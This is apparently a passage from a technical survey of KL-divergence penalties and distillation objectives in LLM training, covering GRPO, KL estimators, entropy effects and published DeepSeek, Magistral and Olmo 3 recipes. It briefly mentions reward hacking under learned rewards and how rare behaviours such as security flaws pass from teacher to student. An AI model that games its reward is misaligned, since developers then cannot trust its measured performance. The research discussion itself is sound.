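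GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that this multiplies the reward's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the problem, but leaves a separate KL penalty unchanged. Relative to the reward, the penalty is therefore five times weaker on a problem the model solves 1% of the time than on one it solves half the time. Putting the KL inside the reward before the division is worse. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their KL terms, and GRPO scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1 however small β is. In the paper's experiments, putting the KL inside the reward made all three models collapse.

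Researchers could instead compare runs that end at the same KL from the reference model, but this favours reverse KL, because its optimum has the highest average reward of any model at the same reverse KL. A fairer design would vary each penalty's coefficient widely and compare the resulting curves of pass@1 against pass@16. Kulkarni and colleagues' tests with four reward weights and three seeds come closest, but they concern a mix of categories rather than distance from a reference model.

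Model size also limits this evidence. The FRPO comparison of KL directions used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues' tests on a 32-billion-parameter model did not include a reverse-KL run. Rankings can reverse between model sizes even when the divergence stays the same. On AIME25, a standard KL penalty scored about 9 points higher in pass@16 than FRPO's version with a 4-billion-parameter model, but 23 points lower with a 30-billion-parameter one.

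## Experiments on distillation

In distillation, a student model is trained to copy a teacher, often without a reward, so the divergence is the training objective rather than a constraint on it. Cristian Buciluă and colleagues proposed the idea in 2006, training small models on synthetic data from larger ones. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained students to match the teacher's output probabilities. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) traces the use of forward KL in distilling neural networks to the 2015 paper.

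MiniLLM, a method that Yuxian Gu and colleagues published in 2024, applied reverse KL to large language models. Gu and colleagues wanted to avoid the nonsense that a small student can produce when forward KL makes it cover everything its teacher might write. In the same year Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues trained students on their own text with a family of divergences that runs from one direction of KL to the other. The family, generalized Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, compares both models with the mixture m = λ × teacher + (1 − λ) × student:

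JS_λ = λ KL(teacher‖m) + (1 − λ) KL(student‖m).

Setting λ to ½ gives the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence. Near λ = 0 the formula approaches λ times forward KL, and near λ = 1 it approaches (1 − λ) times reverse KL. At exactly 0 and 1 the formula is always zero, so software uses plain forward KL at 0 and plain reverse KL at 1.

### Who writes the text

In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Nicolas Zucchet and Scott Linderman separate the source of the training text from the per-token divergence, two choices that developers often make together. Training is on-policy if the student generates the text, and off-policy if the text comes from the teacher or a fixed dataset.

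Developers usually choose the direction of the KL and the model that generates the texts together, because picking a direction for the KL between whole texts settles both. The chain rule turns that KL into per-token KLs averaged over texts from the first distribution, which is the student for reverse KL and the teacher for forward KL.

| Author of the text | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
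|---|---|---|
| Teacher | equals forward KL between whole texts | not a KL between whole texts |
| Student | not a KL between whole texts | equals reverse KL between whole texts |

Most on-policy training doesn't fully minimize the whole-text reverse KL either. An early token affects which contexts the student reaches later, but the usual gradient for each token counts only the divergence at that token's own position. If a bad first step in a proof leads to later disagreements with the teacher, the gradient doesn't penalize the step for them. Including those later effects would make the gradient correct but very noisy.

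### When the student is close to the teacher

The divergence matters little if the student starts close to the teacher and can copy it exactly. Let p and q be the probabilities that the teacher and student give to some token. Raising the token's logit (its raw score before softmax) changes forward KL at the rate q − p. It changes reverse KL at the rate

q × ( log(q/p) − KL(student‖teacher) ).

When q is close to p, log(q/p) is about (q − p)/q, and the KL term is much smaller because it shrinks with the square of the difference between the models. So the second rate is also about q − p. Zucchet and Linderman show that, to first order, every f-divergence whose function f is smooth at 1 has the same gradient up to a constant factor.

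If a teacher gives heads 50% and a student gives it 51%, KL is 0.00020 nats in both directions. If the student gives heads 90%, the values are 0.511 and 0.368 nats, as in the earlier coin example. The approximation requires the ratio q/p to be close to 1 for every token. A low average KL doesn't guarantee this, because rare tokens contribute little to the average.

### Why forward KL raises entropy

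The entropy of the student's next-token distribution measures how uncertain its predictions are. Zucchet and Linderman prove that after training with forward KL, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining forward KL.

Let z be a token's logit, so that q = exp(z)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The forward KL in one context is then

(a term that depends only on the teacher) − Σ p z + log Z.

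Now multiply every logit by 1 + ε. At ε = 0 the divergence changes at the rate Σ q z − Σ p z. A language model can make this change by scaling its last layer, so at the end of training the rate must average zero over all contexts. The logits therefore have the same average under the student as under the teacher. Since log q = z − log Z, the same is true of log q:

average of −Σ q log q = average of −Σ p log q.

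The left side is the student's entropy. The right side is the cross-entropy, which equals the teacher's entropy plus KL(teacher‖student).

Suppose the student can't distinguish two equally common contexts. The teacher gives heads 50% in one and 90% in the other, and the student must use one probability for both. Average forward KL is lowest at 70%. The teacher's entropy averages 0.509 nats and the student's is 0.611, and the difference of 0.102 is exactly the average KL that remains. This equality holds only on average. In the first context, the student's entropy is lower than the teacher's, which is 0.693.

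### Why reverse KL usually lowers it

Reverse KL equals −Σ q log p minus the student's entropy, where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. Minimising the first term shifts the student towards the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, and the second term is the same entropy bonus as in the RLHF penalty. In the two-context example, the student distribution that minimises reverse KL is the geometric mean of the teacher's two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1.

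| Teacher's chance of heads | Teacher's average entropy | Forward-KL student | Reverse-KL student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 0.509 | 70%, entropy 0.611 | 75%, entropy 0.562 |
| 50% and 99% | 0.375 | 74.5%, entropy 0.568 | 91%, entropy 0.306 |

In the second row, the teacher is nearly certain in one of the contexts, and reverse KL makes the student more certain than the teacher is on average. In the first row, the teacher is less certain, and even reverse KL raises the student's entropy. The flatter the teacher's distribution, the less the cross-entropy term of reverse KL depends on which tokens the student gives probability to, so the entropy term dominates.

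Zucchet and Linderman found the same switch in a toy language model with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. A single layer had to predict the teacher's probabilities for each context from a random list of 128 numbers. Reverse KL lowered the student's entropy until there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher became too uncertain, and then raised it. They also found that reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, a result that extends to the whole JS family. With such a teacher and 2,048 contexts, the student's entropy would be about fifteen sixteenths of the way from the teacher's entropy to the maximum possible.

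As λ moved from forward to reverse KL, the toy student's entropy fell gradually when measured early in training but abruptly when measured after convergence. A developer who tunes λ in short runs could therefore miss the abrupt drop that appears in long ones.

### Entropy and loss in pretrained models

Ordinary pretraining minimizes a forward KL, so the identity implies that a converged model's average entropy equals its cross-entropy loss on its training data, even though nobody knows the entropy of the text itself. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2 models (1 to 32 billion parameters) and eight Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion), all of which have public training data.

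Entropy and loss matched closely, although developers usually stop pretraining before full convergence. After supervised fine-tuning, they matched on the fine-tuning data but no longer matched on the pretraining data. Larger models have lower loss and so lower entropy.

This suggests that pretrained models err more by putting probability on text that people wouldn't write than by being too sure of the most likely text. This describes an average, though, so a model can still be overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

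### What lowers entropy in on-policy distillation

Students trained on their own text often end up with low entropy. The cause could be the text or the reverse KL that is usually used with it. To find out which, Zucchet and Linderman trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on maths problems with each combination of text source and KL direction, and repeated the four combinations with teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

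Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher tested and whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. Student-written (on-policy) text gave slightly higher entropy than teacher-written text, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. Reverse KL, not on-policy text, is therefore responsible for the low entropy.

Accuracy depended on how the student picked its tokens. At temperature 1, where a model samples from its exact probabilities, reverse KL slightly improved accuracy on the MATH500 test and forward KL reduced it. At temperature 0.6, which favours likelier tokens, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the untrained model's 42.9%. Much of forward KL's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from extra randomness in sampling, which a developer can reduce after training by lowering the temperature.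 Each combination had only one run, and Zucchet and Linderman did not tune the settings for accuracy.

### Self-distillation and entropy collapse

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Seeing the solution makes the teacher more certain, and the student learns to be more certain without seeing it. The next teacher is a copy of this more certain student. If each round removed 2% of the entropy, about 13% would remain after 100 rounds.

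Zucchet and Linderman studied this loop by training Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions. Their default settings came from earlier work by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues. They used λ = 0.5 and a teacher whose weights were a moving average of the student's, with 95% of the old average kept at each update. They computed the divergence over the student's 100 most likely tokens and grouped the rest into one extra category.

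Switching to reverse KL made entropy collapse. Entropy also collapsed at λ = 0.5 when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student. Shortening the list of tokens raised entropy if the extra category was kept, but made little difference if it was dropped and the remaining probabilities were rescaled. As long as entropy didn't collapse, these settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

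The chemistry runs used one random seed each, but three-seed runs with Qwen3-0.6B on school maths problems gave the same ordering. In the maths runs, training with reverse KL at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ left the model worse than before, while settings closer to forward KL still improved it at three times that rate.

Zucchet and Linderman conclude that the divergence is often "inherited rather than chosen". Developers who want to train on text written by the student derive that method from the reverse KL over whole texts, and so also adopt the reverse KL for each token. Zucchet and Linderman recommend choosing the source of the text and the per-token divergence separately, and using the divergence to control entropy. Published descriptions of the direction can also be wrong. They say that a self-distillation paper by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reports reverse KL but that its code uses forward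 KL.

### Learning facts the student lacks

Forward KL has its clearest advantage when the student has to learn something new. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) also uses a teacher that has seen the correct answer, but trains the student on fixed reference answers. At each token, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The new-facts test covers news from after the model's training, with questions worded differently from the training questions. In the tool-use test, the model has to give the right software command. All the results are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

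| Training | New facts | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50% | 34.02% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers | 36.75% | 60.83% |
| Forward KL, reference answers | 38.00% | 66.30% |
| Reverse KL, reference answers | 11.00% | 55.67% |
| Forward KL, student-written answers | 10.25% | 55.67% |

The gradients above explain why reverse KL struggles with new facts. It multiplies the push on each token by the student's own probability for that token. Suppose the teacher gives the correct name 90% and the student gives it one in a million. Treating everything else as a single alternative, forward KL pushes the name's logit up about 56,000 times as hard as reverse KL does. (Optimizers rescale updates, so the practical difference is smaller, but the weak signal still has to compete with stronger ones from other tokens.)

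The last row shows that the text source can matter as much as the direction of the KL divergence. A student that hasn't learned a fact generates wrong answers, so when trained on its own text, it gets little training in predicting the right answer in the right context. Zucchet and Linderman found that the choice of divergence affected entropy more than the text source did, but that result doesn't carry over to learning facts.

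Zhu and colleagues ran the reverse-KL version once per task and kept the other settings from their forward-KL runs. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵, higher than the rate at which reverse KL was already harmful in Zucchet and Linderman's maths runs, so a lower rate might narrow the gap. Chance is a less likely explanation for the tool-use result, because the forward-KL scores had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over five seeds.

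Self-distillation can collapse even with forward KL. When Zhu and colleagues copied the student into the teacher after every update, accuracy fell to 20.50% on new facts and to zero on tool use. A slowly changing teacher avoided the collapse, as it did in the chemistry runs.

### Distillation during mid-training

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected dataset. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 60 billion more. In the KL rows below, half the loss was next-token prediction and half was the KL to a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are averages over several tests.

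| Method | Reasoning | Factual recall | Reasoning after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 26.1% | 30.3% | 38.5% |
| With forward KL | 36.1% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| With reverse KL | 38.8% | 28.5% | 44.4% |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% |

Both directions of KL greatly improved reasoning and slightly reduced factual recall. Reverse KL improved reasoning more at first, but forward KL did better after post-training. With a 13-billion-parameter teacher, reverse KL stayed ahead by 2.7 points, so neither direction was consistently better. When He and colleagues trained students from scratch on the same mixture of data, moderate use of forward KL improved both reasoning and recall.

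They attribute the loss of recall to the teacher's uncertainty. Teachers were more certain about maths and instructions than about general web text. By the start of mid-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about but only 5% of those it was least certain about, so the teacher gave poor guidance on most of the facts still to learn. For the least certain fifth of facts, the combined loss pushed the correct answer up only about half as hard as next-token prediction alone. The next-token half of the loss accounts for that push, so the teacher's half contributed almost nothing.

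Switch Distillation applies reverse KL to the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most certain and uses next-token prediction for the rest. Replacing reverse KL with forward KL lowered reasoning performance by 2.9 points. Choosing the 20% of tokens at random lowered it by 6.5 points, so the choice of tokens mattered more than the direction of the KL.

### Small students and overconfidence

Reverse KL has its best results with students much smaller than their teachers. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen (2026) trained older models on a fixed set of answers to instructions and scored the students by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

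| Student and teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS | Diversity-aware reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.12 and 1.5 billion parameters | 16.7 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 20.8 |
| GPT-2, 0.34 and 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| OPT, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 20.9 | 21.1 | 21.4 | 23.1 |

Luong and colleagues argue that forward KL makes a small student use its limited capacity on thousands of unlikely tokens, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the likely ones. The advantage of reverse KL shrank from 2.7 points for the smallest student to 0.2 for the largest, which fits this account. Some of the advantage may again come from sampling at temperature 1, which penalizes students with higher entropy.

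The reverse-KL students were also overconfident. Their average confidence was 0.91, which was higher than the teacher's, while the forward-KL students averaged 0.75. The reverse-KL students' text was more repetitive, with 60% of word pairs distinct, compared with 76% under forward KL.

Part of the cause is that the student can lower reverse KL by putting less total probability on the tokens it gets wrong. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. Forward KL leaves the first token's logit alone because its probability is already correct. Reverse KL still pushes that logit up, because using the other two tokens less reduces the penalty for getting their proportions wrong.

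To remove the shortcut, Luong and colleagues split reverse KL into two parts. The first compares how the student and teacher divide probability between the target token and all other tokens, and the second compares how they divide the remaining probability among those other tokens. Ordinary reverse KL multiplies the second part by the student's total probability for the non-target tokens. The diversity-aware version multiplies it by a constant instead, so raising the target token's probability no longer reduces the second part's weight. This version had the best average scores in the table, but it raised the share of distinct word pairs only from 60% to 62%. Most of the loss of variety under reverse KL must therefore have other causes.

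### Choosing the direction token by token

A developer can also vary the direction of the KL divergence according to how certain the teacher is. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) use reverse KL throughout and add forward KL wherever the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats. They had noticed that a student trained with reverse KL was highly uncertain (an entropy of at least 1 nat) at only 6.8% of tokens, compared with 18.5% for its teacher. Such tokens often occur where there are several valid ways to continue a proof.

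The added term raised the share of maths problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 percentage points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 for one with 1.7 billion and 5.1 for one with 4 billion. A general entropy bonus kept the 1.7-billion student about as uncertain as the added term did, but helped it less because it didn't make the student uncertain between the same tokens as the teacher.

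When Jin and colleagues used a single direction throughout, the choice of direction made little difference. On MATH500, the student solved an average of 67.2% of problems when trained with forward KL and 67.8% with reverse KL, and each direction gave the higher score on one of the two AIME competition tests. The comparison changed the estimator as well as the direction, because they computed forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens but estimated reverse KL from the single token that the student had sampled.

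Next-token prediction is a form of forward KL, so their method and Switch Distillation both use reverse KL where the teacher's uncertainty is low and some form of forward KL where it is high. When uncertainty is low, there is usually one good continuation and the student loses little by concentrating on it, but when uncertainty is high, concentrating discards valid alternatives.

Other combinations have also done well, but they provide less evidence about the effect of KL direction. In *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the student learns a reference token more strongly when it underestimates that token, and learns to avoid its own choices when it overestimates them. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 30.2% on six reasoning tests with this method, compared with 26.2% for reverse KL and 26.4% for JS.

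Swift and Psounis report that a mixture of 75% teacher and 25% student worked best in the generalized JS formula. But they give the parameter as 0.25, which in their formula means 25% teacher and 75% student. The first reading is closer to reverse KL and the second to forward KL, so the result doesn't show which direction is better.

### Rare behaviour

A teacher might do something in one answer in 1,000, such as asking permission before deleting a file or adding a security flaw to a program. If the student's rate falls to one in a million, forward KL is 0.0059 nats and reverse KL is 0.0010. If the student never does it, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL stays at 0.0010. Near the one-in-a-million rate, forward KL pushes the student's rate back up about 145 times as hard as reverse KL does.

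The figures swap when the student does something once in 1,000 answers that the teacher does once in a million. Forward KL is then 0.0010 and reverse KL is 0.0059. Forward KL is therefore better at preserving what the teacher rarely does, and reverse KL is better at keeping out what the teacher almost never does. Neither distinguishes good behaviour from bad, so a developer who wants to keep the request for permission and remove the security flaw has to change the teacher or filter its answers.

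These figures are calculated as if each answer were a single choice, but training works token by token. With student-written text, forward KL can raise the probability of the first token of a rare behaviour, but the student isn't trained on the rest of the behaviour until it generates that token itself. Restricting the divergence to a few likely tokens can remove even the first signal, because a token with a probability of one in 1,000 may be excluded. Forward KL's protection can also fail over several generations of students, since small KL errors in each generation can add up to a large one.

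The experiments give only indirect evidence on whether a student would lose its teacher's rare habits. Jin and colleagues measured tokens where the teacher was uncertain, but these weren't rare, since they made up almost a fifth of its text. Luong and colleagues found that reverse KL matched the teacher's less likely tokens poorly throughout training, as the theory predicts. But a poor match on individual tokens doesn't show whether the student would lose a rare habit, and neither group tracked such a habit from teacher to student.

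## What published training recipes do with the KL term

Developers of large reasoning models disagree about whether reward training needs a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses a weak one, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) change how and where KL is used. *Magistral* (2025), from Mistral, and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, remove the penalty. All five use GRPO or a variant of it.

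| Model and stage | Divergence | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reward training | KL(trained‖reference), as printed | Coefficient 0.001; the latest model becomes the reference every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, smaller models | Forward KL, through fine-tuning | 800,000 samples from R1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reward training | KL(trained‖reference), with a corrected estimate | Best strength varies by domain; weak or zero can help in maths |
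| DeepSeek-V3.2, combining specialists | Forward KL, through fine-tuning | Text written by specialist models |
| DeepSeek-V4, reward training of specialists | GRPO | Close to earlier DeepSeek models |
| DeepSeek-V4, combining specialists | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary | Student-written text, more than ten teachers |
| Magistral, reward training | None | – |
| Olmo 3, reward training | None | – |

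These developers all release model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about their training settings, so the table may not reflect what they do.

R1's penalty never limited how far the model could move from its starting point. R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps, so its reference changed about 25 times. In the idealized case described earlier, 26 rounds of 1 nat each would leave the model 676 nats from the original.

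### Why some developers dropped the penalty

*Magistral* gives two reasons for removing the KL penalty. The model moves far from its reference under GRPO anyway, and keeping a second copy of the model to compute the penalty takes computation that Mistral's researchers could not justify. The first reason shows that the usual penalty is too weak to hold the model in place, but it doesn't show that the movement is harmless.

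*Olmo 3* reports that removing the KL penalty allows less restricted updates and did not cause over-optimization or instability. It describes omitting the penalty as common practice and cites earlier systems, including *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, follows DAPO in leaving the term out.

The type of reward probably explains much of this. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the model within the range where its learned reward was valid, and a program that checks maths answers isn't limited to such a range. R1's developers used learned rewards only for general tasks, and they limited reward hacking there mainly by limiting how long the model trained on those rewards. They added preference rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage, because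 longer training with them could lead to hacking.

Dropping the penalty doesn't always work. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained from scratch with GRPO got worse without the penalty when the reward was sparse and came only at the end. The penalty in that paper had a coefficient of 0.04 and kept the model near the version that had just generated the training answers. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers generated several updates earlier, a common way to save time. Their runs without a penalty became unstable, and two of the four penalties they tried prevented this. *Olmo 3* has another safeguard, a correction for differences between the probabilities used in generation and in training, so its success without a penalty might not carry over to a recipe that lacks such a safeguard.

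A successful run without KL shows that its developers found the recipe workable, but not that it was the best or safest available. The reasons above concern stability, cost and performance, and a run could do well on all three while making a rare harmful behaviour thousands of times more likely.

### Three estimates and their gradients

Developers who keep the penalty may still not be minimizing the KL they print. They usually estimate it from sampled tokens, with one of three formulas from a 2020 note by John Schulman. For a token drawn from the trained model π, let w = π_ref/π. Then

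k1 = −log w,

k2 = (log w)²/2,

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

GRPO uses k3. Both k1 and k3 average to the reverse KL, but k3 is usually less noisy. The half-squared log ratio mentioned earlier is k2.

The two coins show how an estimate can be correct on average and still have the wrong gradient. Suppose the trained model is the biased coin, which lands heads 90% of the time, and the reference is the fair coin. Let z be the logit of heads. Raising z slightly changes log π(heads) at a rate of 0.1 and log π(tails) at a rate of −0.9. The true reverse KL is 0.368, and it rises with z at a rate of 0.198. Differentiating each estimate gives a different rate.

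| Estimate | Value on heads | Value on tails | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 |

For k1 the average gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so this penalty only adds noise. Changing z affects the average estimate by changing both the estimate's value on each outcome and how often each outcome occurs. Ordinary software differentiates only the first effect, because it can't differentiate through a random draw.

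The 0.400 for k3 is the forward-KL gradient already noted for GRPO, 0.9 − 0.5. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) pointed out this reversal in GRPO's penalty. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, then analysed all three estimates and confirmed in small simulations that a model trained with k3 converges to the forward-KL optimum. (Both papers call KL(reference‖trained) "reverse".) Tang and Munos also show that the estimate −log w + λ(w − 1) has the right average for every λ, but its gradient is λ times that of forward KL. The effect is accidental, because all the regularization comes from the w − 1 term, which is there to reduce noise.

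In the coin example, k3 pulls about twice as hard as reverse KL would, but it pulls too weakly against behaviour that is new to the model. If the reference gives a token a probability of one in a million and training has raised it to 50%, the gradient on the token's logit is 3.45 with reverse KL and 0.50 with k3. A developer who chose reverse KL to resist such behaviour, but implemented it with k3, would get about a seventh of the intended force.

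### Reward or loss

The result also depends on where the estimate goes. PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In the reward, the estimate is a fixed number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, so the update reflects only the change in how often each outcome occurs. For k1, this change accounts for the whole gradient of the KL divergence. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same average gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

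In the coin example, putting k3 in the reward produces a gradient with the wrong sign. Tails, which the model already produces too rarely, gets the larger penalty, so training makes it even rarer.

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths, with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Their results fit the coin example's predictions fairly well.

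| Estimate and place | Average gradient on the coin (correct: 0.198) | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198 | Stable, best scores |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable, lower scores |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

At a coefficient of 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% on maths and 19% on college science for Qwen, and 16% on maths and 4% on college science for Llama. Lower coefficients gave higher scores for both penalties. The two penalties differ in strength as well as direction, as the coin example shows, so part of the gap may come from strength.

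The k1 estimator also performed poorly in an experiment with diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the model trained with k1 improved at first, then collapsed as its estimated KL fell below zero, though true KL is never negative. Training with k2 stayed stable.

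Zhang and Ba recommend against putting the penalty in the reward for reasoning models. That placement penalizes each token for the divergence of every later token, which is correct for KL between whole answers but didn't help in their long reasoning runs. They instead put a per-token KL in the loss and use estimates whose value and gradient are both correct. Shah and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens in their main comparison, so answer length may explain the disagreement. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches at several answer lengths.

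### Repairing k3

*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps k3 in the loss but multiplies it by π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the model that generated the answer. The gradient of this product accounts for changes in both k3 and the answer's probability, which in the coin example gives 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198.

The factor also corrects for old samples. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 10%, the model that wrote the answers gave it 1%, and the current model gives it 0.01%. Uncorrected k3 pushes the token up with a weight of 1,000 each time it appears. The token would appear once in 10,000 tokens in fresh samples, for an average push of 0.1, but it appears once in 100 in the old samples, which raises the average push to 10. DeepSeek's researchers blame such large weights for noisy updates that degrade the model's text and destabilize training.

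Another repair, used in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, is to report the value of k3 but train on the gradient of k2, which is still biased when samples come from an older version of the model. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a sampled text, which reduces noise and keeps the gradient unbiased.

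### Averaging over tokens and clipping

Even if the gradient for each token is correct, the total may not be the gradient of the printed objective. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* averages over the tokens in each answer and then over answers, so a token in a 100-token answer counts 100 times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer. This scales the reward and the KL penalty equally, so their balance within an answer doesn't change, but the total is no longer the gradient of average reward minus β times KL. *Olmo 3* avoids this length bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch.

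Tang and Munos also show that with k3, the sum of the per-token gradients isn't even part of the gradient of a known divergence between whole texts, because it combines forward KL at each token with contexts that the trained model generated. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* applies k3 to whole answers instead. On fresh samples, this version has the same average value as per-token k3 summed over tokens, but a different gradient.

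GRPO uses clipping to stop rewarding further changes in a token's probability once its ratio to the probability under π_old leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The KL term is outside the clip, so the penalty still applies to those tokens. R1's first stage used ε = 10, which lets a probability rise elevenfold before clipping applies and never limits a fall, because 1 − 10 is negative. DeepSeek's researchers found that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens, while higher values risked instability.

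Clipping can't replace a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference, because π_old changes as the model trains. A very rare token whose probability rose 20% in each of 100 rounds would end up about 80 million times as likely.

V3.2 also uses KL as a filter. It discards answers with below-average rewards if the average of log(π_old/π) over their tokens exceeds a threshold. A recipe could therefore drop the reference penalty in maths and still use KL to select which below-average answers the model trains on.

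### Distillation recipes

DeepSeek changed its distillation method between V3.2 and V4. For V3.2, specialist models wrote training text and the final model learned to predict it, which minimizes forward KL to the specialists. For V4, the final model wrote the text itself and was trained to minimize reverse KL to the specialists. This stage replaced the reinforcement learning on mixed tasks used for V3.2. Because the direction of the KL and the source of the text changed together, we can't tell from V4's performance which change helped.

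*DeepSeek-V4* reports that estimating the KL from only the token the student sampled, as earlier work did, makes gradients noisy and often destabilizes training. DeepSeek therefore computes the KL over the whole vocabulary. This requires more than 100,000 probabilities per position from each teacher, which is too many to store, so DeepSeek saves each teacher's last internal state and recomputes the probabilities as needed during training.

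The objective printed in the V4 report is a weighted sum of the KL divergences to all the teachers. Taken literally, it would pull every answer towards a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' distributions, so the coding expert would influence maths answers. But the report describes the student as learning from whichever expert suits the task, and the system sorts training samples by teacher, so each sample probably has only one teacher.

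The k3 problem can also affect research on distillation. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares forward KL over the teacher's most likely tokens with a "reverse-KL" version that differentiates k3 directly. Forward KL scored higher at most checkpoints and kept entropy higher at all of them. But Tang and Munos's result implies that the second version also follows forward KL on average, with more noise, so the experiment may be comparing two estimates of the same KL direction.

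Such mix-ups are easy to make in verl, a widely used open-source training library. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes verl's separate settings for the KL estimate and for how the gradient flows through it. A user who combined k1 with direct differentiation would get a KL gradient that averages zero.

### When the paper and the run differ

The mismatch sometimes appears within a single paper. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, includes a k3 penalty in its GRPO objective but lists the penalty's coefficient as 0.0 in its table of settings. A reader who looked only at the formula would think the recipe keeps the penalty.

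A difference between a paper and its code is harder to notice. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, derives its method from reverse KL, by showing that the gradient equals that of maximizing a reward implied by the demonstrations in the teacher's prompt. But as mentioned earlier, its code uses forward KL, according to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. If so, the paper's main result, that one model learned three tasks in sequence without losing the earlier ones, is evidence for forward KL on student-written text, which the derivation doesn't cover. Anyone who rebuilt the method from the printed formula would be using reverse KL, which made entropy collapse in Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation runs.
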